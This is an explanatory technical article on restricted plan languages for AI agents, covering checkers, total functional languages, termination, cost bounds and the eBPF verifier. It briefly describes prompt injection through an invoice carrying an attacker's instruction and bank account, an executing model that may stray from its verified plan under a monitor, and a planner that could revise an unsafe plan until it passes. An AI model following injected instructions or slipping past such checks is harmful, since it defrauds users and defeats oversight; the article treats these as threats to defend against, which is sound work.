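# Restricted and non-Turing-complete languages for AI agent plans

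## What a restricted plan language is and what it is meant to guarantee

A restricted plan language is a programming language or structured document format in which an AI agent writes out its actions in advance. Its designers have removed some of the power of ordinary programming languages. An AI agent here means a large language model connected to outside software, so that it can read a mailbox, query a database or instruct a bank. Many agents choose one action at a time and look at each result before choosing the next. An agent with a plan language first writes a complete program, called the plan, which a person or a second program examines before any of it runs.

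The restrictions are meant to make that examination easier. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can tell whether any given ordinary program will ever stop, and the same holds for most other interesting questions about what a program will do. If a language is weak enough, a general method can answer some of these questions for every program written in it. Which questions it can answer depends on what the designers removed from the language, and people who recommend such languages often have different guarantees in mind.

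### Planner, checker and interpreter

The planner is the language model, which turns a user's request into a plan. The checker accepts or rejects the plan. The interpreter is a fixed program that executes an accepted plan and passes on the plan's tool calls. Tool calls are requests to outside software such as a payment service, a search engine or another model.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a complete, working restricted plan language. The planner runs once per request and returns a list of steps in JSON, a plain-text format for nested lists and named fields. The language has six kinds of step: fetch a stored result, call a tool, send text to an isolated second model that has no tools, show something to the user, branch on a condition, and loop over the items of a collection. The values in a step are constants, variables, fields of variables, or lists and objects that combine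 these. The language has no arithmetic, and the planner cannot define functions. A condition compares two values with one of seven operators or tests whether a value exists.

The checker then makes two passes. The first confirms that the plan is well formed, for instance that every variable is defined before it is used. The second labels every value for secrecy and trustworthiness and tracks the labels through all the steps. The checker rejects the plan if a secret value would reach a tool that isn't cleared for it. The interpreter runs the steps of an accepted plan in the order written and cannot add, drop or rearrange them.

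The agent commits to a plan this early because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. Girrens and Wang open with an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account and a malicious instruction. An agent that reads the invoice before deciding what to do next may follow the instruction, so their planner finishes before the invoice arrives. The attacker's account number can still end up in a payment the user wanted, which is why the checker also tracks whether data is trusted. Meijer (2025), in *Guardians of the Agents*, compares this approach with the standard defence against SQL injection, where a database keeps commands separate from the text users type in. He calls the sequence "generate, verify, then execute", and prefers it to monitoring a running agent because a monitor may intervene only after the agent has read the private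 mail.

Checkers of this kind rely on static analysis, which works out a program's properties from its text without running it. The methods range from simple inspection to theorem proving. A later talk, *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026), proposes testing plans against business rules with Horn clauses and SMT solvers. Horn clauses are rules of the form "if these conditions hold, so does this one", and SMT solvers are programs that search for values that would make a logical formula true.

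Designers disagree about what should follow a rejection. SPA ends the request and gives the planner no explanation, since a planner that received error messages could keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) instead returns a diagnosis, and the planner repairs and resubmits the plan up to a fixed number of times. In the paper's worked example, the request is to cancel an airline booking. The plan looks up the booking, computes its age and cancels if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, but it omits a check, required by company policy, that the customer has not flown any of the flights. The checker, which uses the automated verifier Dafny, finds the omission before any tool call takes place.

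Soteria also departs from the basic design by having a language model execute the plan by default. The model may stray from the plan, so He and colleagues add a monitor that checks each tool call and blocks any that break a rule. A proof about a plan applies to the agent's actions only to the extent that the interpreter follows the plan.

### An invoice plan in ordinary Python

Suppose a company's agent has to deal with unpaid invoices. It matches each invoice to a purchase order, the company's own record of what it agreed to buy. It asks a manager to approve any invoice above $1,000, pays the ones that match, and tries again when the bank's service fails. A model writing ordinary Python might produce this plan:

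```python
def current_order(number):
    order = get_order(number)
    if order.replaced_by:
        return current_order(order.replaced_by)  # FORBIDDEN: general recursion
    return order

for invoice in list_unpaid_invoices():
    total = eval(invoice.total_text)             # FORBIDDEN: run-time code
    order = current_order(invoice.order_number)
    if order.amount != total:
        continue
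    if total > 1000 and not ask_manager(invoice):
        continue
    while True:                                  # FORBIDDEN: unbounded loop
        try:
            pay(invoice.supplier, total)
            break
        except BankUnavailable:
            wait(60)
```

The function `current_order` deals with amended purchase orders. If order 17 has given way to order 18, the function calls itself on 18. Should a clerk have entered 17 as the replacement for 18, the chain goes round for ever. (The usual Python interpreter would abort after about a thousand nested calls, but that is a setting of the interpreter and no property of the plan.)

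The `eval` line handles totals that suppliers write as calculations, such as "12 * 85.50". Python's `eval` runs text as program code, so if a supplier puts a call to `pay` in that field, Python will execute it. The `while True` loop repeats until the bank responds, so it never stops if the bank never recovers. The `for` loop near the top is harmless by comparison, because the length of the invoice list fixes the number of passes once the list has arrived.

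A language without the three forbidden constructs can still express most of this. `for attempt in range(5)` replaces the endless retry, a tool that returns the latest version of an order replaces the recursion, and the invoice service can supply the total as a number. SPA's language is stricter. The planner would have to write the `and` condition as nested branches, and it could not write the retry at all, even as a loop over a list of five attempts, because in SPA a failed tool call ends the whole request.

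### What no checker can decide in general

A language is Turing-complete if it can express every computation that any computer program can perform, including those that never end. Python and nearly all other general-purpose languages are Turing-complete.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a function `halts(p, x)` always returned the right answer for program `p` on input `x`. Somebody could then write a second program, `contrary(p)`, that calls `halts(p, p)`, loops forever if the answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. When run on its own text, `contrary` would do the opposite of whatever `halts` returned. That answer would therefore be wrong, so `halts` cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no algorithm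 gives the right answer for every instance.

The programs that cause trouble need not look complicated:

```python
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = 3 * n + 1
```

The loop halves an even number, and triples an odd one and adds 1. Starting from 12, it passes through 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before it stops at 1. Computers have confirmed that it stops for every positive whole number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹, but nobody has proved that it always does. The lack of a proof for this one program does not establish undecidability. However, John Horton Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can tell, for every set of rules of a similar kind and every starting number, whether the sequence reaches 1. Each set of rules multiplies a number by a fraction that depends on its remainder when divided by a fixed number.

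Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is undecidable, where non-trivial means that some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether the word `pay` occurs in a plan, which a search can answer. It does cover whether the plan will ever make a payment. Adding the line `pay()` to the end of any program that makes no payments produces a program that pays exactly if the original one stops, so a checker that could always tell whether a program will pay would also solve the halting problem.

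A checker can still determine whether particular programs halt. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) compares language models with existing verification tools that approximate the answer for C programs, and requires a model to supply a formal witness when it predicts that a program will run forever. But a checker for a Turing-complete language must either answer "unknown" for some plans or make errors in one direction. If it rejects every unknown, it rejects some good plans. A restricted language also rejects some good plans, but it does so using rules about their form, which are available to the planner before it starts writing.

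### Restricted does not mean weaker

Removing constructs from a language often doesn't reduce what it can compute, because the remaining constructs can imitate the missing ones. Adam Vartanian explains this in *It doesn't have to be Turing complete to be useful* (Increment, 2018), using the lambda calculus as one example. It contains little except functions but is still Turing-complete. To weaken a language, designers have to remove something that universal computation needs. In practice, this is repetition without a limit known in advance, whether written as a `while` loop or as a function that calls itself.

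Many restricted languages for model-written code do not try to guarantee that programs terminate. In *SeqMaestro* (2026), a model writes small Python functions to analyse genetic sequences, and the system inspects the structure of each function before running it. It rejects `eval`, `exec`, `compile`, `getattr`, file access and any import outside a short list. These checks are strict, but they allow `while` loops and recursion, so the accepted language is still Turing-complete. *STELP* (2026) lets each deployer configure a "safe grammar", a subset of the language chosen to suit the use and the tolerance for risk. One of its examples is a flight-booking plan with an invented tool call and an infinite loop. A configuration that blocks only outside packages or network sockets would restrict the language considerably but still allow such a loop.

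A language that is not Turing-complete can still have programs that never end. For example, if a language's only instruction is "loop forever", none of its programs stops. The useful languages are the narrower class of total languages, in which every accepted program ends with a result on every input. Even for total languages, some questions about how a program behaves across all inputs are undecidable.

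Other guarantees do not depend on limiting what the language can express. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) writes plans in a form of the lambda calculus and secures them with labels on data. It proves that a plan has no authority beyond a library of trusted tools, even if an attacker fully controls the model that wrote it, as long as the plan contains no explicit instruction to trust a doubtful value. The theorem concerns where information goes and does not establish that the plan will stop.

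### Four different aims

**The plan ends.** A language without unbounded loops or general recursion guarantees this because the plan's text is finite and each loop's number of passes is fixed before it begins, so the total number of steps is finite. This assumes that every tool call returns and every collection is finite. The guarantee covers only a single plan, so an agent loop that keeps requesting new plans needs its own limit. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), a formal model of agent configurations, includes an automatic check for loops that lack one.

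He et al. verify a property they call progress, which requires that every intermediate state of a plan is reachable and always has some way out. Progress does not guarantee termination, because a plan that alternated forever between two states could meet both conditions.

**Its cost is bounded.** Where all loops run over collections, a checker can compute a limit from the text. It adds the costs of successive steps, takes the larger of two branches, and multiplies the cost of a loop's body by the number of items. For the rewritten invoice plan with *N* invoices and at most *R* attempts at each payment, there is one call to list the invoices and then, for each invoice, one order lookup, at most one question to the manager, at most *R* payment calls and at most *R* calls to `wait`, one after each failed attempt:

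calls ≤ 1 + *N*(2 + 2*R*)

With forty invoices and five attempts, the plan makes at most 481 calls. Before execution, however, the checker has only the formula, because *N*, the number of invoices, is unknown until the first tool result arrives. Calculating a fixed maximum in advance also requires a cap on the length of the list. A plan that is guaranteed to end can still make too many calls to be practical, so a useful limit on the number of calls is a stronger requirement than termination.

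**A checker can list the plan's possible tool calls.** If the language bans `eval` and other ways of creating code at run time, and requires the plan to name each tool directly, a checker can collect the names by reading the plan. For the invoice plan, the list is `list_unpaid_invoices`, `get_order`, `ask_manager`, `pay` and `wait`. The list can include tools that a particular run doesn't call, such as `pay` on a day when no invoice matches, but it is enough to show an administrator that the plan cannot delete files. The endless retry loop does not affect the list, so a Turing-complete language can provide this guarantee. A language in which every plan ends could still fail to provide it if plans could build tool names from text.

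**A reviewer can read it.** In Meijer's design, the system translates a plan into a short English explanation that keeps the tool calls in place, so a user can trace every step. The automatic check still decides whether the plan is safe. He warns that people who are asked for consent at every tool call end up clicking "Allow" without reading. Small languages can make plans easier to read, but not always. The Increment article cites regular expressions, the compact patterns that programmers use to search text, as a weak language that people struggle to read. Restrictions can even make a plan harder to read. For example, SPA's ban on joined conditions simplifies the analysis but makes the plan longer.

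The main types of plan format meet these aims to different degrees. Total functional languages build programs from functions and allow recursion only where it is guaranteed to end. Datalog is a logic language of facts and rules over a finite set of values. A state machine is a finite list of states with rules for moving between them. A behavior tree is a tree of conditions and actions that a controller re-evaluates at short intervals. The entries below assume that every tool call returns.

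| Format | Ending | Bound on cost | List of tool calls | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Python | No guarantee | None | Not while `eval` and similar functions remain | Familiar, but generated code hides behaviour |
| JSON step lists, as in SPA | Yes, for finite collections | Yes, once collections have a maximum size | Yes; each tool step names its tool | Explicit; nested conditions grow long |
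| Total functional languages | Yes | Finite, possibly enormous | Yes, if plans must name tools directly | Needs training in functional programming |
| Datalog | Yes | For a fixed query, polynomial in the amount of data | Yes, where the designers allow tool calls at all | Short rules; the order of work is not visible |
| Restricted Python dialects | Only without `while` and recursion, or with a limit on steps | Depends on the dialect; a limit on steps supplies one | Yes, without `eval` and `getattr` | Familiar |
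| State machines | Yes, if each move uses up part of a finite input; otherwise cycles can repeat for ever | Proportional to the length of that input | Yes, if each transition names its tool | Clear as a diagram while small |
| Behavior trees | Each pass ends; the passes may go on for ever | Per pass only | Yes, at the ends of the branches | Clear as a diagram while small |

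## Total functional languages as plan formats

In a total functional language, a plan is a set of functions, each of which must return a result for every possible input. The functions are written as equations, and a computer runs them by replacing each function call with the right-hand side of the matching equation until only a value is left. David Turner argued in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995) that functional languages should exclude computations that never finish, and he presented the same discipline again in *Total Functional Programming* (2004).

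Turner had teaching and mathematical proof in mind. In Miranda or Haskell, the law `e - e = 0` can fail, since `e` might never finish computing and so have no value to subtract. If every computation ends, the usual laws of arithmetic and proofs by induction apply to programs unchanged. That would also help anyone who wants to prove properties of an agent's plan beyond termination.

### Turner's rules

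Turner requires every built-in operation to return a value, even where mathematics leaves it undefined. He sets 0/0 to 0. For the first item of an empty list, he suggests returning either a default supplied by the programmer or a marker for "nothing there". An order lookup in an invoice plan would likewise have to return either an order or "no such order", and the plan would have to handle both. The division convention is riskier where money is involved, since a missing quantity could produce a unit price of 0 without raising an error.

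He also bans data types that contain functions whose input is of that same type. A programmer could apply such a function to a value that contains the function itself, creating an endless loop without a recursive definition.

The most important rule for plans is that a function may call itself only on a piece of its input, such as the rest of a list after the first item. This restriction, called structural recursion, ensures that the calls end if the input is finite, because each piece is smaller than the whole.

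To ensure inputs are finite, Turner separates data from codata, which may be infinite. A list of this morning's unpaid invoices is data, while a stream of all the invoices that will ever arrive is codata. The language doesn't allow ordinary recursion over codata. A program may still define a stream if each step delivers an item before the next begins, which is how Turner would model an operating system or another service that never shuts down. In *Ensuring Termination in ESFP*, Telford and Turner have the compiler enforce both restrictions.

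The language is still powerful under these rules because its functions can take other functions as arguments. Turner, citing a result of Kurt Gödel's, points out that it can express every function that first-order arithmetic can prove to be total. He also estimates that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already obey the recursion rule, though this is an impression from working through examples, not a count.

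### Checking the invoice plan

Rewritten as functions, the invoice plan's main loop, its search for the current purchase order and its endless retry look like this:

```haskell
payAll []               = Done
payAll (invoice : rest) = settle invoice (payAll rest)

latest number = case replacement number of
    None      -> number
    Some next -> latest next          -- REJECTED

retry invoice = case pay invoice of
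    Paid        -> Done
    Unavailable -> retry invoice      -- REJECTED
```

Here `[]` is the empty list, and `invoice : rest` is a list whose first item is `invoice`. The function `settle` handles one invoice, then continues with the rest of the plan. The tool calls `pay` and `replacement` need special treatment because a mathematical function always returns the same output for the same input, but an external service such as a bank may not. A plan can represent a tool call as a request with instructions for every possible reply, and leave the interpreter to send the request. McBride's *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* represents recursive calls as trees of requests and replies, and the same structure suits tool calls.

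Abel and Altenkirch, in *A Predicative Analysis of Structural Recursion*, describe a checker called foetus that accepts recursive calls only on structurally smaller arguments. Applied to this plan, a checker of that kind would find each place where a function calls itself and compare the argument there with the function's own input:

- `payAll` receives `invoice : rest` and calls itself on `rest`, which is a piece of that list. The checker accepts it.
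- `latest` receives `number` and calls itself on `next`, which came from the order service. Nothing in the text shows that `next` is smaller, so the checker rejects it.
- `retry` calls itself on the same invoice it received, so the checker rejects that too.

A counter repairs the retry:

```haskell
retry 0     invoice = GaveUp
retry (n+1) invoice = case pay invoice of
    Paid        -> Done
    Unavailable -> retry n invoice
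```

Turner's language builds each whole number by adding one to the number before it, so `n` counts as a piece of `n+1`. The plan can now call `retry 5 invoice`, and it must specify what happens after the fifth failure. A countdown works for `latest` too. Turner notes that a countdown can repair any algorithm whose running time has a computable upper limit, though he concedes that it "wins no prizes for elegance".

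A function that always terminates can also replace the plan's `eval` line. The language can define a data type for arithmetic expressions, in which a product contains two smaller expressions, and the function evaluates those two before multiplying the results. If a supplier wrote a payment command in place of an amount, the command could not run, because the data type cannot represent it.

### Functions that end but fail the check

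Turner gives the example of a fast method for computing powers. To find *x* to the power *n*, it squares *x* and halves *n*, rounding down, with an extra multiplication whenever *n* is odd:

```haskell
pow x 0 = 1
pow x n = if odd n then x * pow (x * x) (n / 2)    -- REJECTED
                   else     pow (x * x) (n / 2)    -- REJECTED
```

Repeated halving always reaches 0, so the function ends. But the only immediate piece of 13 is 12, and the function jumps to 6. The checker doesn't know enough about division to see that 6 is smaller, so it rejects the definition. Turner's repair first converts *n* to binary digits:

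```haskell
pow x n = powBits x (bits n)

powBits x []           = 1
powBits x (On  : rest) = x * powBits (x * x) rest
powBits x (Off : rest) =     powBits (x * x) rest
```

For 3 to the power 13, `bits` returns the binary digits of 13, lowest first, as On, Off, On, On. The function multiplies 3, 81 and 6,561 to get 1,594,323. Each call now works on the rest of the list, and the method is as fast as before. The repair depends on `bits`, which Turner assumes is built in, so the language's designers have to make sure that `bits` always terminates.

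Agda, a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs together, rejects an example from McBride. His function `fusc` returns 0 for 0 and `fusc (fusc n) + 1` for *n* + 1, which is a roundabout way of returning its input unchanged. Agda's termination checker accepts the inner call because its argument is *n*. It rejects the outer call because that call's argument is the result of the inner one, and showing that this result is no larger than *n* requires information about what `fusc` computes.

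Lean, another proof language, lets the programmer supply the missing proof of termination. For the power function, the programmer names *n* as the quantity that shrinks, and Lean checks a proof that half of *n* is less than *n*. Turner considered this more general approach but rejected it because he wanted a language that beginners could use without writing proofs. A language model may be better than a beginner at writing them, but each proof is another chance for it to fail. Programmers can also bypass the termination check, in Lean by marking a function `partial` and in Agda by declaring that the function terminates. A plan checker built on either language would have to reject plans that do this.

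Dhall, a language for configuration files created by Gabriella Gonzalez, avoids the checking problem by having no recursive definitions. Programs repeat work only through built-in operations that go once through a list or count up to a given number. A Dhall program produces data and cannot call a payment service, so an invoice plan would be a function that takes the list of invoices and returns a list of payment instructions for the interpreter to carry out. If a step depends on an earlier reply, such as the manager's approval, the planner would have to divide the work into stages. Dhall also cannot compare two pieces of text while a program runs, so the plan could match invoices to orders by number but not by supplier name.

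### Why a plan cannot interpret its own language

Evaluating arithmetic is easy for a total language, but evaluating whole plans is another matter. An old result in computability theory implies that a total language cannot express its own interpreter, and Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, give the short proof. Suppose the language contained a function *u*(*p*, *x*) that returns the result of running program number *p* on input *x*. The language could then also express

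*q*(*x*) = *u*(*x*, *x*) + 1

Let *c* be the number of the program *q*. Running *q* on *c* gives *u*(*c*, *c*) + 1. But *u*(*c*, *c*) is by definition the result of running *q* on *c*, so this result would have to equal itself plus one. In a Turing-complete language there is no contradiction, because the computation never ends.

Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, nevertheless constructed a self-interpreter for F-omega, a typed language in which every program terminates. In their system the representation of a program carries the program's type, and type checking rejects the step *u*(*x*, *x*) that the proof depends on. Their interpreter only has to recover a program from its representation, which is less than most programmers expect of an interpreter. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, showed that their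 conditions allow a self-interpreter for practically any total language with numbers and pairs. He thought his construction abused the definition and asked for a better one.

Ding and Zhang considered an interpreter that receives programs as plain text, checks their types and reports any errors. They proved that F-omega cannot express both this interpreter and a simple function that joins the text of two programs. The result applies to agents because language models produce plans as text. Engineers must write the interpreter for a total plan language in a stronger language. A plan also cannot run an arbitrary second plan that arrives in an email, unless the interpreter is available to it as a tool. This restriction is desirable for most agents. Turner adds that a total language can interpret weaker languages, and that the theorem does not rule out writing its compiler in the language itself.

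### How much longer total programs can be

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that restricting a language to programs that always halt can make some programs vastly longer. One version of the argument uses an ordinary program that contains a number *k* and lists all programs of up to 2^*k* characters in the total language. On input 1 it runs the first listed program on 1 and adds 1 to the result, on input 2 it runs the second on 2 and adds 1, and so on. It returns 0 for inputs beyond the end of the list.

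An ordinary program can run every program of 2^*k* characters or fewer in a total language and give a different answer from each on at least one input. It always ends, because all the programs it runs do. No total program of 2^*k* characters or fewer can do the same job, but a longer one can, since a finite table of answers is enough. The ordinary program's length grows only with the number of digits in *k*. The argument still works if a faster-growing computable function replaces 2^*k*, so no computable function limits how much longer the total version may have to be.

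Nobody would want to run that program as a plan. Turner found that the restriction had only a small drawback for everyday algorithms. Quicksort breaks the recursion rule, but an equivalent sort that first builds a tree obeys it and makes exactly the same comparisons. However, he could not find a natural way to express Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor.

### What remains undecidable

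Even if every plan ends, some questions about plans have no general answer. McBride shows how a total language can run any Turing machine, the idealised computer in Turing's proof, on a limited supply of fuel. Each recursive step uses one unit, and when the fuel is gone the program reports that it has no result. For any given machine, the language can therefore define this function:

```haskell
test n = if stopsWithin n machine then 0 else 1
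```

The function always ends, because it simulates at most *n* steps. It returns 0 for some *n* if and only if the machine eventually stops. An algorithm that could tell whether any given total program ever returns 0 would therefore solve the halting problem. The same function shows that no algorithm can always tell whether two total programs are equivalent, because the machine never stops if and only if `test` is equivalent to a program that always returns 1.

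A plan could obtain *n* from a tool and pay an invoice if `test n` is 0. No general method can determine whether some value of *n* would lead to a payment. Once *n* is known, running `test` shows whether that value does. If the language put a maximum on *n*, a checker could in principle try every value.

McBride also objects to the usual claim that total languages give up Turing-completeness. Whoever runs the program can keep adding fuel, so the program and its operator together can carry out any computation.

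### Fixed combinators in place of model-written code

Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, tested functional control on texts too long for a model to read reliably in one go. They started from Recursive Language Models, a method that stores the text in a programming session. The model writes Python to search the text, split it and call copies of itself on the pieces, and it controls when the process stops. Their system, λ-RLM, replaces the model's code with a fixed library of combinators, small functions for building larger ones. `SPLIT` cuts a text into *k* pieces, `MAP` applies a function to each piece, `FILTER` discards some of them, and `REDUCE` merges the answers.

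The model sees the opening of the text and its length, and picks one of six task types, such as search or pairwise comparison. A conventional program looks up the plan for that type and chooses *k* and a maximum piece size *t*. The system splits the text until no piece is longer than *t*, asks the model about each piece, and merges the answers. Because the model doesn't write the plan, the experiment measures the value of fixed control but doesn't show how well a model would write plans in a total language.

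For a text of *n* tokens, the word fragments that models read, Roy and colleagues calculate the number of model calls as

calls = *k*^*d* + 1, where *d* = ⌈log_*k*(*n*/*t*)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For an input of 128K tokens, with pieces of at most 32K and *k* = 2, the system splits the input into halves and then quarters, so *d* is 2. It makes four calls for the quarters and one to choose the task type, for a total of 5. The actual number of calls can differ from this count, which the paper presents as exact. Plans for summarising and for searches that combine several documents need at least one more call to put the answer together, and filtering can remove pieces before the model reads them.

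The paper's termination proof assumes that the model always returns and that the other combinators are total. It covers only this program, and the language does not guarantee that others terminate. The Y-combinator in the paper's title allows unrestricted recursion, which most typed versions of the lambda calculus exclude, as *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* (Turner, 2006) explains. Turner's recursion rule would reject the program because a checker cannot tell from the program text that the pieces `SPLIT` returns are parts of the input. In Lean, the program would need a proof that each piece is shorter than the original.

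Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM with free-form code on nine models and four tasks: finding a single fact, aggregating information, comparing pairs of items, and answering questions about code. λ-RLM was more accurate in 29 of the 36 comparisons and faster in all 36.

| Models | λ-RLM more accurate | Free-form code more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (7 to 8 billion parameters) | 12 | 0 |
| Medium | 11 | 1 |
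| Strong | 6 | 6 |

With the small model Qwen3-8B, average accuracy rose from 13.8% to 35.7%, and average time fell from 229 seconds to 57. Accuracy rose most on the pairs task, by 28.6 points across all models, because λ-RLM uses the model only to label items and forms the pairs with ordinary code. Four of the seven losses were on questions about code, where free-form programs could divide files by function or go back over earlier passages. The code test has only 23 questions, so one answer changes the score by about four points, and free-form code won by 2.6 to 6.4 points.

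The paper's advice on the number of pieces, *k*, is inconsistent. One theorem finds that *k* = 2 minimises cost. In a test with Qwen3-8B on the aggregation task, choosing *k* at random between 2 and 100 reduced accuracy from 48.3% to 31.5%, which Roy and colleagues take as support for the theorem. Yet they attribute the drop partly to *k* = 2 giving too few pieces, and their worked example uses *k* = 5. The theorem minimises cost rather than errors and assumes a fixed maximum piece size. Their detailed algorithm instead sets that maximum to the smaller of the model's reading limit and *n*/*k*, so a low *k* can leave longer pieces, which models read less accurately.

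All nine models date from 2024 or 2025 and are no longer current. λ-RLM's accuracy advantage was smallest with the models that write code best, so it may well be even smaller with their successors.

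## Why a plan that must end can still run too long

Suppose a company wants to match 1,000 invoices with 1,000 purchase orders and 1,000 delivery notes. A plan with three nested loops could try every combination and call a matching tool for each one:

```python
for invoice in invoices:
    for order in orders:
        for note in delivery_notes:
            match(invoice, order, note)
```

The plan has no `while` loop and no recursion, so it must end, and it passes a termination check. But it makes 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 billion tool calls. At 0.1 seconds each, the calls take 100 million seconds, or a little over three years. If every invoice lists the numbers of its order and delivery note, a better plan looks up both and calls the matching tool once per invoice. That plan also passes the check, but it makes only 3,000 calls and finishes in five minutes.

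### The LOOP language

Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs* (1967), asked whether someone could look at a program's text and work out an upper limit on its running time. They invented a small language, now called LOOP, for which the answer is yes. Its programs keep whole numbers in named registers. A program can copy one register to another, add 1 to a register, set a register to 0, or repeat a block of instructions between `LOOP X` and `END`. The value of X on entry fixes the number of repetitions, even if the block then changes X. This program therefore doubles X and stops:

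```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

If X starts at 5, the block runs five times and X ends at 10. If the program reread X before each pass, the loop would never end.

A second loop around the first produces powers of two:

```
X = 0
X = X + 1
LOOP N
  LOOP X
    X = X + 1
  END
END
```

X starts at 1 and doubles N times, so it finishes at 2^N. For N = 10 that is 1,024. For N = 50, a computer that performs a billion additions a second needs 13 days.

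A third loop can repeat the whole calculation, using each result as the next N:

```
X = 0
X = X + 1
LOOP M
  N = X
  X = 0
  X = X + 1
  LOOP N
    LOOP X
      X = X + 1
    END
  END
END
```

Each pass of the outer loop replaces X with 2^X. Starting from 1, X becomes 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536. The fifth pass would set X to 2^65,536, a number of 19,729 digits, which the program has to reach by adding 1 at a time. No computer could finish, although the program has only twelve instructions and its input is 5.

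Meyer and Ritchie proved that the depth of nesting limits how fast a program's running time can grow. They defined a series of functions in which each one applies the function before it *x* times, starting from 1. For positive *x*, the series begins

*f*₁(*x*) = 2*x*, *f*₂(*x*) = 2^*x*, *f*₃(*x*) = a tower of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below

The running time of a program with *k* instructions and loops nested *n* deep is at most *f*ₙ applied *k* times to the largest input. At depth one, this limit is proportional to the input. At depth two, it is a stack of exponentials whose height depends on the length of the program, and at depth three the height also depends on the input. Meyer and Ritchie admitted that such limits have little practical value, writing that a program that really needed *f*₇ steps "might just as well contain an infinite loop".

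Three nested loops over fixed lists of *n* items make only *n*³ calls. LOOP programs can grow much faster because one loop can change the register that sets the length of the next. A plan can do the same if it can build a list and then loop over it. For instance, each repetition of `items = items + items` doubles the list. Designers can prevent this by allowing loops only over collections that tools return. A plan with loops nested *d* deep then takes at most roughly *n*^*d* steps, where *n* is the size of the largest collection. Even this may be too many, as the matching plan shows.

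### Ackermann's function

Some functions always give a result but grow too fast for any LOOP program. The best-known example is Ackermann's function, here in its common two-input form:

A(0, *n*) = *n* + 1
A(*m* + 1, 0) = A(*m*, 1)
A(*m* + 1, *n* + 1) = A(*m*, A(*m* + 1, *n*))

The calculation always ends, because each call either lowers *m* or keeps *m* the same and lowers *n*. But raising *m* by 1 is much like adding another level of loops. A(2, *n*) is 2*n* + 3, A(3, *n*) is 2^(*n*+3) − 3, and A(4, 2) is already 2^65,536 − 3. A LOOP program has a fixed depth of nesting, so if *m* is large enough, the function outgrows that program's limit.

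Turner's total functional language can express Ackermann's function, so a plan written in it could run even longer than any LOOP program of similar length and still pass the termination checker.

### Why the estimates are often too high

The nesting depth of a program can be a poor guide to its actual running time. Meyer and Ritchie give this example, in which P stands for any program at all:

```
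T = 0
LOOP T
  P
END
```

P never runs, however deep its own loops are. A checker could recognise this case, but no algorithm recognises all such cases. Meyer and Ritchie proved that, for programs with loops nested three or more deep, it is undecidable whether a program runs within the limits for the next lower depth. Any checker for LOOP that never underestimates running time will therefore overestimate it for some programs.

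A weaker language allows exact answers to some of these questions. Ben-Amram and Pineles (2014) analyse programs written as flowcharts annotated with information about their loops. Their method always determines correctly whether the running time is polynomial, meaning bounded by a fixed power of the input size. It would distinguish the matching plan from one that doubles a list on every pass, but it would not reject the matching plan, because *n*³ is a polynomial.

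### XML documents and Linux kernel programs

Repetition doesn't require loops. XML, a text format for structured data, lets a document define an entity, which is a short name for a longer piece of text. An entity may use other entities but may not refer to itself, even indirectly, so replacing the names with their text always ends. In the "billion laughs" attack, a document defines `lol` as three letters, `lol1` as ten copies of `lol`, `lol2` as ten copies of `lol1`, and so on up to `lol9`. The document is less than a kilobyte long, but expanding `lol9` produces a billion copies of `lol`, or about 3 gigabytes of text. Many XML readers now limit expansion or reject entity definitions. A plan language that allows named sub-plans has the same weakness, even if it bans loops and recursion, because each sub-plan can call the one before it ten times.

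The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, accepts small add-on programs in a format called eBPF, which administrators use for monitoring, security and network traffic. Before the kernel loads a program, a verifier examines its possible paths and rejects it unless it appears safe and certain to end. The designers relaxed the rules over time. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, they first allowed no loops, then bounded loops, then a function called `bpf_loop`, and then iterators. `bpf_loop` runs another function a given number of times, and that function can itself call `bpf_loop`. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, expected worst-case instruction counts and the limit on stack depth (the memory available for nested function calls) to prevent nested loops from running almost forever.

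In *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023), Jia, Sahu and colleagues built a program that did what LWN had thought impossible. It made nested calls to `bpf_loop` that read and wrote random entries in a table, and the verifier accepted it. The program ran for 800 seconds while holding a lock that other parts of the kernel depend on, long enough to cause stalls. They calculated that deeper nesting, combined with jumps between eBPF programs, could extend the running time to millions of years.

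That figure is an extrapolation. In *Enabling BPF Runtime policies for better BPF management*, Sahu and Williams (2023) put the running time for nested loops alone, at the greatest permitted depth, in the order of hours. Even that is extremely long for code inside a kernel. The thirteen ordinary eBPF programs they timed each finished in under 7 microseconds.

### Static cost analysis

The remedy is to calculate the most work a program could do before it runs, and to reject the program if that is too much. The calculation uses the same method as the formula for the invoice plan, except that it can assign a different amount of work to each kind of operation.

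Sahu and Williams built such an estimator into the eBPF verifier. They timed the kernel functions that eBPF programs call, then had the verifier add up the times along every path. At each `bpf_loop`, it multiplies the time for one pass by the number of passes. Their test program drew a random 32-bit number and printed one message if the number was above 10. Otherwise, it ran a 100-pass loop nested inside a 10,000-pass loop. Only about one run in 390 million takes this slow path, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. The estimated worst case was 180 milliseconds, and the slow path took 125 milliseconds when run.

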